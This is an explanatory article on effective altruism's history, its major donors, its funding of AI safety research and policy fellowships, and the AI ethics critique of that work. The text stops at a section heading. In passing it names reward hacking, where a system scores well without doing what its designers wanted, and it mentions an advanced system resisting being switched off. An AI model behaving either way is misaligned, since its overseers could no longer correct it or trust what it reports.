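# Effective altruism's influence on AI safety discourse and on journalists who write about AI

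## What effective altruism is and who its AI donors are

Effective altruism is a movement and a loose set of organisations whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and act on their conclusions. It began in the late 2000s among philosophers at Oxford and charity analysts in the United States. Many members and several of the largest donors now consider advanced AI one of the most serious dangers facing humanity. Their money has funded researchers, policy advisers in Washington and, more recently, journalists.

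### From malaria nets to AI

In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two former hedge fund analysts, founded GiveWell to find out which charities achieve the most per dollar. Two years later the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with the physician Bernadette Young, started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. It was followed by 80,000 Hours, a careers service named after the rough number of hours in a working life. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011 or 2012, depending on the account. According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, people from that organization and 80,000 Hours coined it when they set up a joint charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism.

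The classic early recommendation was the insecticide-treated bednet. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, puts the cost of saving a child's life with bednets at about $5,500, while governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one. If good causes differ that much, choosing the cause matters more than almost anything a donor does afterwards, and the best cause may turn out to be something other than malaria.

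Effective altruists compare causes as different as malaria and AI by their scale, neglectedness and solvability. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* explains this test for people choosing a career. Scale is how many people a problem affects, how badly and for how long. Neglectedness depends on how much money and labour already go to the problem. It matters because people make the easiest gains first, so if two problems are equally large and one gets ten times the resources, an extra person will find progress on that one roughly ten times harder. Solvability, which others call tractability, is how much progress more work would bring. The test multiplies the three factors, so a problem can score poorly on one and still rank first.

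In 2016 Karnofsky argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI was that sort of problem, making the case for it at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he had helped to start. He gave at least a 10% chance that AI would bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within 20 years. He expected the results to be mostly good, and his rough impression was that an accidental global catastrophe was not very likely. But he thought the stakes were enormous and that few people were working on the danger, most of them in organisations already linked to effective altruism. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He also warned that the work could backfire. He believed that raising the profile of AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate portrayals in the media, which could lead to premature regulation. By 2025 the same grant-maker was helping to pay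 for reporters who cover AI, through the nonprofit Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

### The arithmetic and the objection to it

Karnofsky's case relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a donor's choices.

A donor who spent $10 million on bednets, at $5,000 per life saved, would almost certainly save 2,000 people. If the same money spent on AI research had a one-in-a-million chance of averting a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people alive, its expected value would be 8 billion divided by a million, or 8,000 lives, four times as many as the bednets would save. If the disaster would also prevent a trillion future people from being born, the same chance would be worth roughly another million lives, and the expected value of the research would be about 500 times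 that of the bednets.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Because it counts future people, it makes existential risks (risks of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) matter far more than their death toll among the living would suggest. But people who care only about those now alive can still put AI first if they think the danger is high enough, so a writer who worries about AI catastrophe need not be a longtermist.

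Philosophers have defended much larger numbers than these. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill hold that any reasonable estimate of the expected future population is at least 10<sup>24</sup>, according to Thornley's *Summary* of their paper. From this they calculate that spending $100 on preventing pandemics adds around 200 million lives in expectation. The best ways to help people today save about 0.025 lives for the same amount.

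The standard objection is that this reasoning is fanatical, because it lets a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweigh any amount of good that a donor could do with near-certainty. In the invented example, a donor who funds the research has a 999,999 in a million chance of saving nobody, when the nets would have saved 2,000 people. The probability is also a guess. If it were one in a billion instead of one in a million, a difference that no test could detect, the research would be worth only about 1,000 lives, half as many as the nets.

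Thornley writes that Greaves and MacAskill count this among the most pressing objections to their view. They reply that refusing ever to act on small probabilities has implausible consequences of its own, and that the probabilities that matter here may not be so small. The second reply is the more important one for AI, since Karnofsky's estimate of 10% is not a small probability. But he was estimating the chance that the technology would arrive, and the chance that a particular grant prevents a disaster is much lower and much harder to estimate.

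A separate objection is that nobody is wronged by never being born, so the trillion should be left out of the sum. Greaves and MacAskill answer that shaping the values of a future superintelligence would still matter, because it could prevent a great many bad lives. Some people who take the long view also object to focusing only on extinction and similar outcomes. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that many actions could greatly influence the long-term future in other ways, and that treating existential risk as the only priority can lead to harmful decisions.

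### How far the movement turned

Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who shared effective altruism's aims, left one of the movement's conferences in 2015 worried. He wrote that effective altruism had started out fighting global poverty and was now "more and more about funding computer science research" to prevent an AI apocalypse. *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a reply from inside the movement, quotes his complaint and urges members to take it seriously. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews describes himself as "whiffing it in 2015" and says he now takes the wild-seeming forecasts of AI's believers much more seriously.

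In 2016 the careers service 80,000 Hours scored AI risk as over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, according to *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, although readers could change the assumptions and get their own ranking. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced that its new effort would go to helping people manage the arrival of AGI, meaning AI about as capable as humans in every area.

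Effective altruists are divided over which causes to prioritise. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises a 2024 survey of roughly 1,850 people in the movement. Around 70% rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority, and a similar share said the same of global health and poverty. Asked how to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave on average 35% to longtermist causes and almost 37% to helping people in the near term, with much of the rest going to animals. The most engaged respondents leaned further towards AI, and they are presumably the most likely to run organisations or hand out grants. Still, knowing that a journalist is an effective altruist does not establish what they think about AI, since they may care mainly about another cause, such as animal welfare.

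### The donors

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are the most important funders by a wide margin. Moskovitz founded Facebook with Mark Zuckerberg and others in 2004 and later co-founded Asana, a project-management software company. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) put his fortune at $10 billion. Tuna was a Wall Street Journal reporter when they met. Moskovitz and Tuna say in *Our Story* that they started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011, intending to give away the vast majority of their wealth.

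Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It chose causes and grants, and the couple supplied most of the money. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. By then the couple had given over $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), to causes including global health, farm animals, housing and AI, which the organization had funded since 2015.

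Two accounts of the renaming differ in emphasis but could both be true. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that the staff had mostly worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and that the old name no longer suited a body advising many donors. Tani's report for the news site Semafor, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025), mentions the change alongside the organisation's annoyance at critical press, especially a series in Politico, and its hiring of political communications staff.

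Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, made his money as one of the founding engineers of Skype. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and has long funded research on AI risk. Much of his giving now goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where panels of outside advisers recommend grants.

Sam Bankman-Fried was briefly the movement's most famous donor. He said he had gone into finance because of "earning to give", the advice that some people do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating the proceeds. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, brought him a fortune that at one point exceeded $22 billion, according to Kahn (2022) in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*. The FTX Future Fund, his main vehicle for longtermist grants, opened in February 2022 with plans to give at least $100 million in its first year, and reported $160 million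 in awards by September.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. The Future Fund's team resigned together, saying they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business behind it and doubted that it could honour many of its grants. MacAskill, who had advised the fund, wrote of his "utter rage" at Bankman-Fried and said that anyone who had committed fraud had abandoned the movement's principles. Moskovitz wrote that the movement had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or supplied a convenient rationalisation for it, and that either was bad. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

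Newsrooms were among those that lost expected funding. Building a Stronger Future, a foundation Bankman-Fried had set up with his brother, had promised the investigative outlet ProPublica $5 million for reporting on pandemics and bioterrorism, and had made a smaller grant to Vox. Kahn reported that ProPublica received a first instalment before the foundation put the rest on hold. The Future Fund had also pledged $7.5 million to the research site Our World in Data, whose trustees turned the money down after making checks.

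All three fortunes also bought stakes in Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude.

People often group two other funders with these donors. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, shares their concern but is a separate organisation with its own leadership and donors. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in its early days to pass on to researchers, according to Open Philanthropy. It is not entirely separate, since Open Philanthropy funded the same grant programme and Tallinn co-founded the institute. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, also funds work on AI. It comes from a different tradition, concerned with the power of technology companies and their effects on society, and is not an effective altruist funder.

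### Four kinds of affiliation

Critics often call a writer "EA-linked" without specifying the link. The phrase can mean that the writer shares the movement's beliefs, takes its money, works for one of its organisations or is close to somebody who does. A writer can have one of these ties without the others, and each matters to readers for different reasons.

Belief is the hardest to pin down. *Effective altruism in depth* counts anyone who applies the movement's principles to find better ways of helping as taking part, including many people who would never use the label. Signing Giving What We Can's pledge is more definite, though MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* pointed out in 2022 that signers did not have to show they had given anything to appear on the public list. Even though a writer who believes in effective altruism has no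 funder to please on that account, readers may wonder whether the writer is fair to people who disagree and how belief affects which events the writer considers news, as they may with a Catholic who covers the Vatican.

When a donor pays for a fellowship or a reporting project, someone outside the newsroom can cut off the money. Many newsrooms respond with a firewall, a rule that funders have no say over what gets covered or how. Tarbell has one, and Tani found that its fellows work under the editors of the outlets that host them. But a firewall doesn't control how funders choose people. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Tallinn's Cambridge centre, told MIT Technology Review that a few key funders "either consciously or unconsciously select for the ideas that most resonate" with them. He was talking about research, but a fellowship for journalists could favor certain ideas in the same way without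 anyone giving an order.

An employer has more direct power than a grant-maker, because it assigns the stories, edits them and decides who gets promoted. That applies even to staff with no interest in effective altruism. ProPublica's reporters on the pandemic project, for example, worked for an outlet partly funded by Bankman-Fried, whatever they thought of longtermism. The influence of a past job is harder to judge. Shakeel Hashim was the Centre for Effective Altruism's head of communications when FTX fell, and he declined to answer Kahn's questions about it. He later founded Transformer, a publication about AI. How long a job like that stays relevant depends a good deal on whether the new work covers the old employer.

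Personal ties, such as a spouse at an AI company or a close friend at a grant-maker, are the hardest for outsiders to check. A writer may struggle to report something damaging about someone close to them, and handing the story to a colleague may be a better remedy than disclosing the tie. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. When Tani asked a leading thinker on media ethics in nonprofits about the Tarbell fellowships, the ethicist declined to comment because they were "conflicted out" by ties to one of the organisations involved.

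## How effective altruist money built the field of AI risk research

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Three years later the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published his thought experiment about a machine that is told to make paperclips and uses up the world doing it. Few computer scientists took much notice. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics thought the subject "very fringe". Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, is Coefficient Giving, and much of the article criticises the AI safety community that Coefficient funds.

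Donors tied to effective altruism paid for the salaries, training courses, prizes and student career advice that separate an academic field from a handful of enthusiasts. The community that grew up around this money is usually called AI safety, and its main concern is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The fullest outside account of how it recruits and what it counts as knowledge is "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety". Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, who did the research at Princeton, published it in *First Monday*, volume 29, in April 2024.

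### From a career guide to a job

Ahmed's team began in 2022 by examining grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund to see who did AI safety work. They also studied 80,000 Hours and its job board, as Ahmed explained in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. She has also interviewed people in the field, and a companion project asked people who work on alignment (getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values) what they do every day and how they know they are making progress. The *First Monday* study describes one community and has no comparison group, so it can't show whether climate scientists or development economists recruit very differently.

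The team concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into one community. They examined online community-building, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, according to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked.

Online community-building consists of career advice and web forums. The 80,000 Hours job board sorts vacancies by cause, and Ahmed found that it directed people who feared an AI catastrophe to jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, and later at Microsoft and in the British government. Newcomers meet the field's ideas on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers also publish. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits authors once existing members trust them, and its moderators say that having a job in alignment is not enough. Transformer described the discussions on both sites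 as unusually detailed and good-natured. But Krueger has written that unsupported claims on LessWrong, such as the claim that AIs will be "rational agents", lead some established academics to think its users are overconfident and ignorant.

Effective altruists publish estimates of when AI will match human beings and how likely it is to kill them, and these forecasts add urgency to the research and affect what people do with their time. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years might conclude, "We can't be standing around writing." Donors also pay for forecasting directly. In November 2026 the prediction market Manifold announced $275,000 in funding from donors who give through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. In 2024 Ahmed wondered what people who said the world had three to five years left would say when the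 time was up. Two years into that period, Dylan Matthews answered that they had been right a lot.

Research papers turned a philosophical worry into problems a graduate student could work on. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with this change. It described five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure its designers chose without doing what they wanted. Much of the later work appeared first on forums or as preprints, without peer review. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations properly. Ten papers coded by one person is very little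 evidence, and Navaie treats the study as a pilot. But if such checks were routine, at least one of the ten papers would probably have cited one.

Prizes pay people to think about questions the funder has chosen. *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* describes a competition that awarded $225,000 in prizes to six essays in 2023. Open Philanthropy was looking for considerations that might change its views about when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. This was unusual for a grant-maker, and it invited disagreement, but people who thought timelines and catastrophe were the wrong subjects had little reason to enter.

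By late 2026 a newcomer could enter the field quickly. Suppose a software engineer reads a career guide and takes a course from BlueDot Impact, which has trained people in AI safety since 2022. BlueDot offers grants of up to $20,000 for small projects. The application takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in five days on average. It also offers career grants to people who leave their jobs to work full-time on AI safety or biosecurity. These generally start at $20,000 and can reach $200,000, and a decision takes about 12 days. The engineer might then apply to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with established researchers. Applications to MATS have risen roughly twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. The engineer could then seek a job at a research nonprofit, such as Redwood Research or Apollo Research, or at an AI company, where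 Ahmed guessed that alignment work might pay $400,000.

Coefficient Giving has funded organisations at several of these steps. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that it awarded BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and in September 2026 transferred its career grants programme to BlueDot, with money to run it. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,000. Redwood is also a Coefficient grantee, and MATS depends on what Transformer calls "a tight circle of EA-aligned donors".

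Researchers could take this money without becoming effective altruists. Ahmed found most of her interviewees earnest, and many did not call themselves effective altruists or believe in longtermism. In a podcast transcript, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), she said that some Future Fund grants went to computer science professors who wanted a semester off teaching and thought of the money as just a grant from somewhere. Within the community, the LessWrong post *Now What* mocks the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that anyone who recruits two people has doubled their impact; if everybody did that, nobody would be left to do the research.

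### Who pays, and how much

Manifund, a platform for small grants that appears in its own list of funders, keeps the most detailed running tally of AI safety giving. It warns that many of its numbers are best guesses from public information. These are its figures as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Grant-maker funded mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna |
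| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Adviser to major donors |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Swiss nonprofit |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Pool of more than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn's money, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz's |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Platform for several donors, launched in 2026 |
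| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Multi-donor fund for urgent grants |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Four smaller funders | about $7m | about $33m | BlueDot, GTR, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund |

The 2025 column adds up to about $566 million, and Coefficient's share is 72%. That share is probably a little high, because Coefficient's $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Without that fund, the share falls to about two-thirds. The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, of which Coefficient would supply 54%, but its $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, and nobody outside Coefficient knows how much will go to AI. Some money is also counted twice, for instance when Coefficient funds BlueDot and BlueDot makes the grant.

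More of the field's funding depends on Dustin Moskovitz than Coefficient's share suggests, because he now gives through other channels too. He supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, compared with Tallinn's $34 million, and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money goes to causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* put AI's share at 86%.

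Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety has grown very fast. Longterm Wiki repeats an estimate that it spent about $46 million in 2023, when it was probably already the world's largest funder in the field. Comparisons between years are rough because grants often reach the public database months late. Soon after Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient, Transformer counted a little over $205 million in its AI grants since January 2024. The database now shows $324 million from the same programme for 2025 alone. It still omits some of the biggest awards, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution in July 2026 and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood.

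Donors from outside the movement have begun to fund the field. The Schmidts gave less than 2% of the 2025 total. They and the OpenAI Foundation are expected to supply about 15% in 2026, nearly all of it from the foundation. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not published a list. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* said that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from donors new to the cause. Manifund's totals also exclude whatever Anthropic's staff and investors may give away in the coming years.

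The largest omission is what AI companies spend on their own safety research. They don't publish comparable totals, and Transformer reports that they do a growing part of the work. Coefficient therefore provides about two-thirds of charitable grants, but a smaller, unknown share of all the money that pays AI safety researchers. The figure also leaves out government funding and gifts in kind, such as the computing power that Nvidia promised to British researchers in October 2026 and values at $250 million over five years. A journalist who writes that effective altruists fund AI safety is right about the nonprofits and the training courses, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay their own researchers.

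Coefficient invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, which creates a conflict of interest because its policy grants might affect them. In October 2026 it said that by default the shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation, a bednet charity, and not to Coefficient or Good Ventures, so that Coefficient has no financial stake in these companies. This does not address the concern that a single funder decides which researchers have jobs.

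### The two statements of 2023

For the field's first two decades, its warnings reached mostly people who already followed the subject. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within six months two open statements about the danger had made front-page news.

The Future of Life Institute published the first, an open letter, on 22 March 2023. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks; Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and Steve Wozniak of Apple. The institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and its Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 had already attracted wide support, and *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) says that several thousand AI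 researchers signed the principles. Despite Tallinn's part in the institute, it is a separate organisation, so the letter was not an effective altruist project.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released the other statement on 30 May. It was one sentence long and said that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. This statement had a closer link to effective altruism, since Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the centre. But it made news because the signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics quickly pointed out that the executives had commercial reasons to describe their products as enormously powerful. That motive is harder to attribute to Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about the risks.

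The movement had helped to pay for people who could draft a statement, collect signatures and ring reporters, but it did not pay Hinton or Wozniak to agree. An editor who had never heard of effective altruism would still have had good reason to cover either statement.

### The charge from AI ethics

Some of the sharpest objections came from AI ethics researchers, who focus mainly on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Timnit Gebru, one of the best known, helped lead Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. The pause letter cited that paper, and Gebru and her co-authors replied that the letter ignored the harm AI systems were already causing.

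In the WIRED article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) described effective altruism as "an overwhelmingly white male group" with alarming influence. She wrote that its ideology was driving the AI research agenda and creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems", ironically in the name of safety.

The grant figures support her claim about the agenda, at least among nonprofits and their trainees. Her claim about the race is harder to check, but some insiders now agree with part of it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts in the field about topics including their community's mistakes. The mistakes they named included supporting the leading AI companies and so speeding up the race. Nobody knows how much slower the race would have been without that support, given the billions that Google and Microsoft had available.

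In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres set out a larger theory in "The TESCREAL bundle", which appeared in the same issue of *First Monday* as Ahmed's study. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and "rationalism" here refers to the community around LessWrong. The others share, to varying degrees, a hope that technology will remake humanity and carry it into space.

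Torres, who spent ten years in these circles, told Hendrix that profit explains at most half of what the leading AI companies do. In Torres's account, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind because they had absorbed the idea that superintelligence would be the most important event in history, bringing either utopia or extinction. Torres makes the same argument about OpenAI and Anthropic. On this view, people who fear AGI and people who are building it belong to one tradition, and the fear gives the builders a reason to build it before anyone else does.

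The link to eugenics comes from transhumanism. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in the 1950s, was later president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the bundle is a second wave of eugenics that kept the first wave's ideas about IQ and its ambition to produce superior beings, now with machines. Ahmed adds that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discusses selecting human embryos for desired traits. As an alternative, Gebru and Torres recommend ordinary engineering, in which people build systems for a defined purpose, such as diagnosing a disease, and can test them against that purpose.

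Their history is more convincing for Bostrom than for Holden Karnofsky, who came to AI from comparing charities. Ahmed answers this with an argument from the researcher Mollie Gleiberman that effective altruism uses its public causes, bednets and animal welfare, to smuggle in its core transhumanist ideas. But Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours both published their case for working on AI risk in 2016, with reasons and numbers, which makes the smuggling claim less plausible.

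People worried about machines taking over long before any of these donors were born. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 of a catastrophe in which machines came to dominate. Gebru and Torres could reply that they are writing about who revived the worry and paid to spread it, and Wiener's earlier warning does not contradict their account of that.

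Defenders also say that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word eugenics, also developed correlation and regression, which researchers now use to measure racial bias in algorithms. Even if Gebru and Torres were right about every source of the community's ideas, only evidence about AI could show whether an advanced system would resist being switched off. The origins of a community's ideas are better evidence of what it tends to overlook.

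The strongest counterargument is that eminent scientists outside the movement came to share the fear. Hinton is the clearest case, because he had spent his career building neural networks and says their progress changed his mind. When Rolling Stone asked him about the risks Gebru had written about, he said being overtaken by smarter machines was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Russell and Bengio are slightly weaker examples, because Open Philanthropy helped launch Russell's research centre at Berkeley in 2016 and later funded safety work at Bengio's institute in Montreal. It is hard to believe that a grant persuaded either of them, though both had been hearing the arguments for years.

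Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quotes Hinton's remark as an example of what the field ranks low, and tries to measure the result by using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. This contrast is partly a result of the method, because each paper could belong to only one class, and the definition of ethics included discrimination while the definition of safety did not. A paper about a racist chatbot would therefore nearly always have counted as ethics. Silva would say that the field itself uses these definitions, and that the paper is objecting to them for that reason.

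### How separately the two groups work

In a December 2025 study, Roytburg and Miller examined whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to remove false matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, about 45% used only safety terms, 46% used only ethics terms, and fewer than 10% used both.

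They then mapped co-authorship among people with more than one paper and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. When they shuffled the camp labels at random, separation this strong almost never appeared. Contact between the camps depends on very few people and papers. 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between them, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raises same-camp collaboration to 90.7%.

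The word "schism", which Roytburg and Miller use, may be too strong. Of the 4,564 authors in their network, 51% had used both safety and ethics terms somewhere in their papers. Random shuffling shows only that the pattern isn't due to chance. Vision and language researchers might be just as far apart without anyone calling it a schism. The study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the safety community publishes, so the real gap could well be wider. Roytburg and Miller also did not examine funding, so they cannot show that effective altruist money caused the separation.

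Roytburg and Miller suggest that the two sides differ over what matters. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction draws money and attention, in both research and press coverage, away from people AI is hurting now. Some engineers answer that demands for justice are hard to turn into changes in a model.

Much safety research belongs to neither camp. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, nearly all peer-reviewed, and found that the most common topic was how systems cope with noisy data and unusual inputs. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see this work as a continuation of the safety engineering behind aircraft and medicines, and they worry that treating AI safety as a synonym for preventing extinction drives away the researchers who do it. Their search ended in November 2023, and its terms included "robust", which was bound to bring in a lot of ordinary engineering.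 Their point about the name is still useful to reporters, because effective altruist donors built the part of the field that studies catastrophe, and that part has largely taken over the name "AI safety".

### Insularity and the fading label

The 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* also listed insularity among their community's mistakes, and that criticism has grown since 2025. An article in Transformer shows how closely connected the field is. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. When the article appeared, he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled such conflicts of interest in good faith, but outsiders have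 no way to check this.

A small research community can also settle on a fashion too quickly. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks this happened with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is doing by examining its internal parts. He called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to the subject rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences.

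Safety researchers have practical reasons for not publishing at conferences. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even fast conferences take three months, which in this field is "like three years in the rest of the world". Krueger collected less flattering explanations in 2023, including "We don't know how to write ML papers." Still, a lot of safety research does reach conferences. The 2,874 safety papers that Roytburg and Miller studied all come from published proceedings.

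The new funding platforms may concentrate influence further. Lightcone Commons, which expected to advise on about $45 million in its first round, is a project of Oliver Habryka, who also runs LessWrong. Its 15 evaluators include Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz. Alexander and Mowshowitz, who interpret the field for the public in widely read newsletters about AI, now also help decide which parts of it get money.

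Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a political version of the complaint, arguing that a technical community raised the alarm about extinction before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into politics. The same donors had placed advisers in Washington, a more direct route to power that did not require such a coalition.

Many people in the field have stopped calling themselves effective altruists. Ahmed remembers meeting people as early as 2019 who wore the movement's merchandise but said they just liked the community. After FTX collapsed, people had more reason to distance themselves from the movement, and as AI became a mainstream subject, they had less need for its philosophy to justify working on it. Some local effective altruism groups have taken neutral names or become AI safety groups. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017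 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, closed in August 2026 and was replaced by the Transformative AI Fund. The change was partly a rebranding, but the departing managers also cited friction over which grants they could make.

Some members regret the change. They say effective altruism was supposed to be about comparing causes, and that people who join only for AI may never ask whether they could do more good elsewhere. Others think a label that scares off allies is not worth keeping.

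## The Horizon fellowships and RAND's part in the 2023 executive order

The Horizon Institute for Public Service and the RAND Corporation drew the most attention in Washington of any recipients of effective altruist money. Horizon is a young nonprofit that pays specialists in AI and biotechnology to work in government offices and think tanks. RAND is a large think tank that has advised the American government since the 1940s, and its staff helped write President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Both received money from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Brendan Bordelon, who covered technology lobbying for Politico, described these ties in a series of articles in late 2023.

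### How the fellowship works

Horizon chooses the fellows itself. Applicants for the 2027 class submit written answers, then go through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to Horizon's call in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). They need to know their technology but don't need policy experience. Fellows train part-time and online from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write a memo, and then meet people from the policy world over a weekend in Washington.

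Fellows look for a host in April and May. They decide which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews. Most get more than one offer. Past hosts include the Commerce and State Departments, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House committee on competition with China, and think tanks of various leanings. Junior fellows spend six months at a think tank. Other placements last a year, with the chance of a second.

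Horizon pays fellows' salaries while their hosts direct the work, so a Senate office that takes a fellow gets a full-time expert without paying for one. Base pay for the 2027 class is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, a new level for people with long careers. Everyone also gets $17,000 towards benefits.

The arrangement is legal. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a Fortune newsletter that summarised Politico's first article.

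By the summer of 2026 Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni, and it reported that over 90% of the alumni had moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. TechCongress, a rival programme, placed 15 technologists in Congress in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving* page. Horizon's total covers several years and includes placements at think tanks, so the two programmes probably place similar numbers in any one year. Horizon was also expanding into more senior jobs. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes a new scheme to send experienced people to executive-branch offices working on AI security as soon as possible. Pay starts at $170,000, or $250,000 for the most senior.

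### From Open Philanthropy's programme to a separate institute

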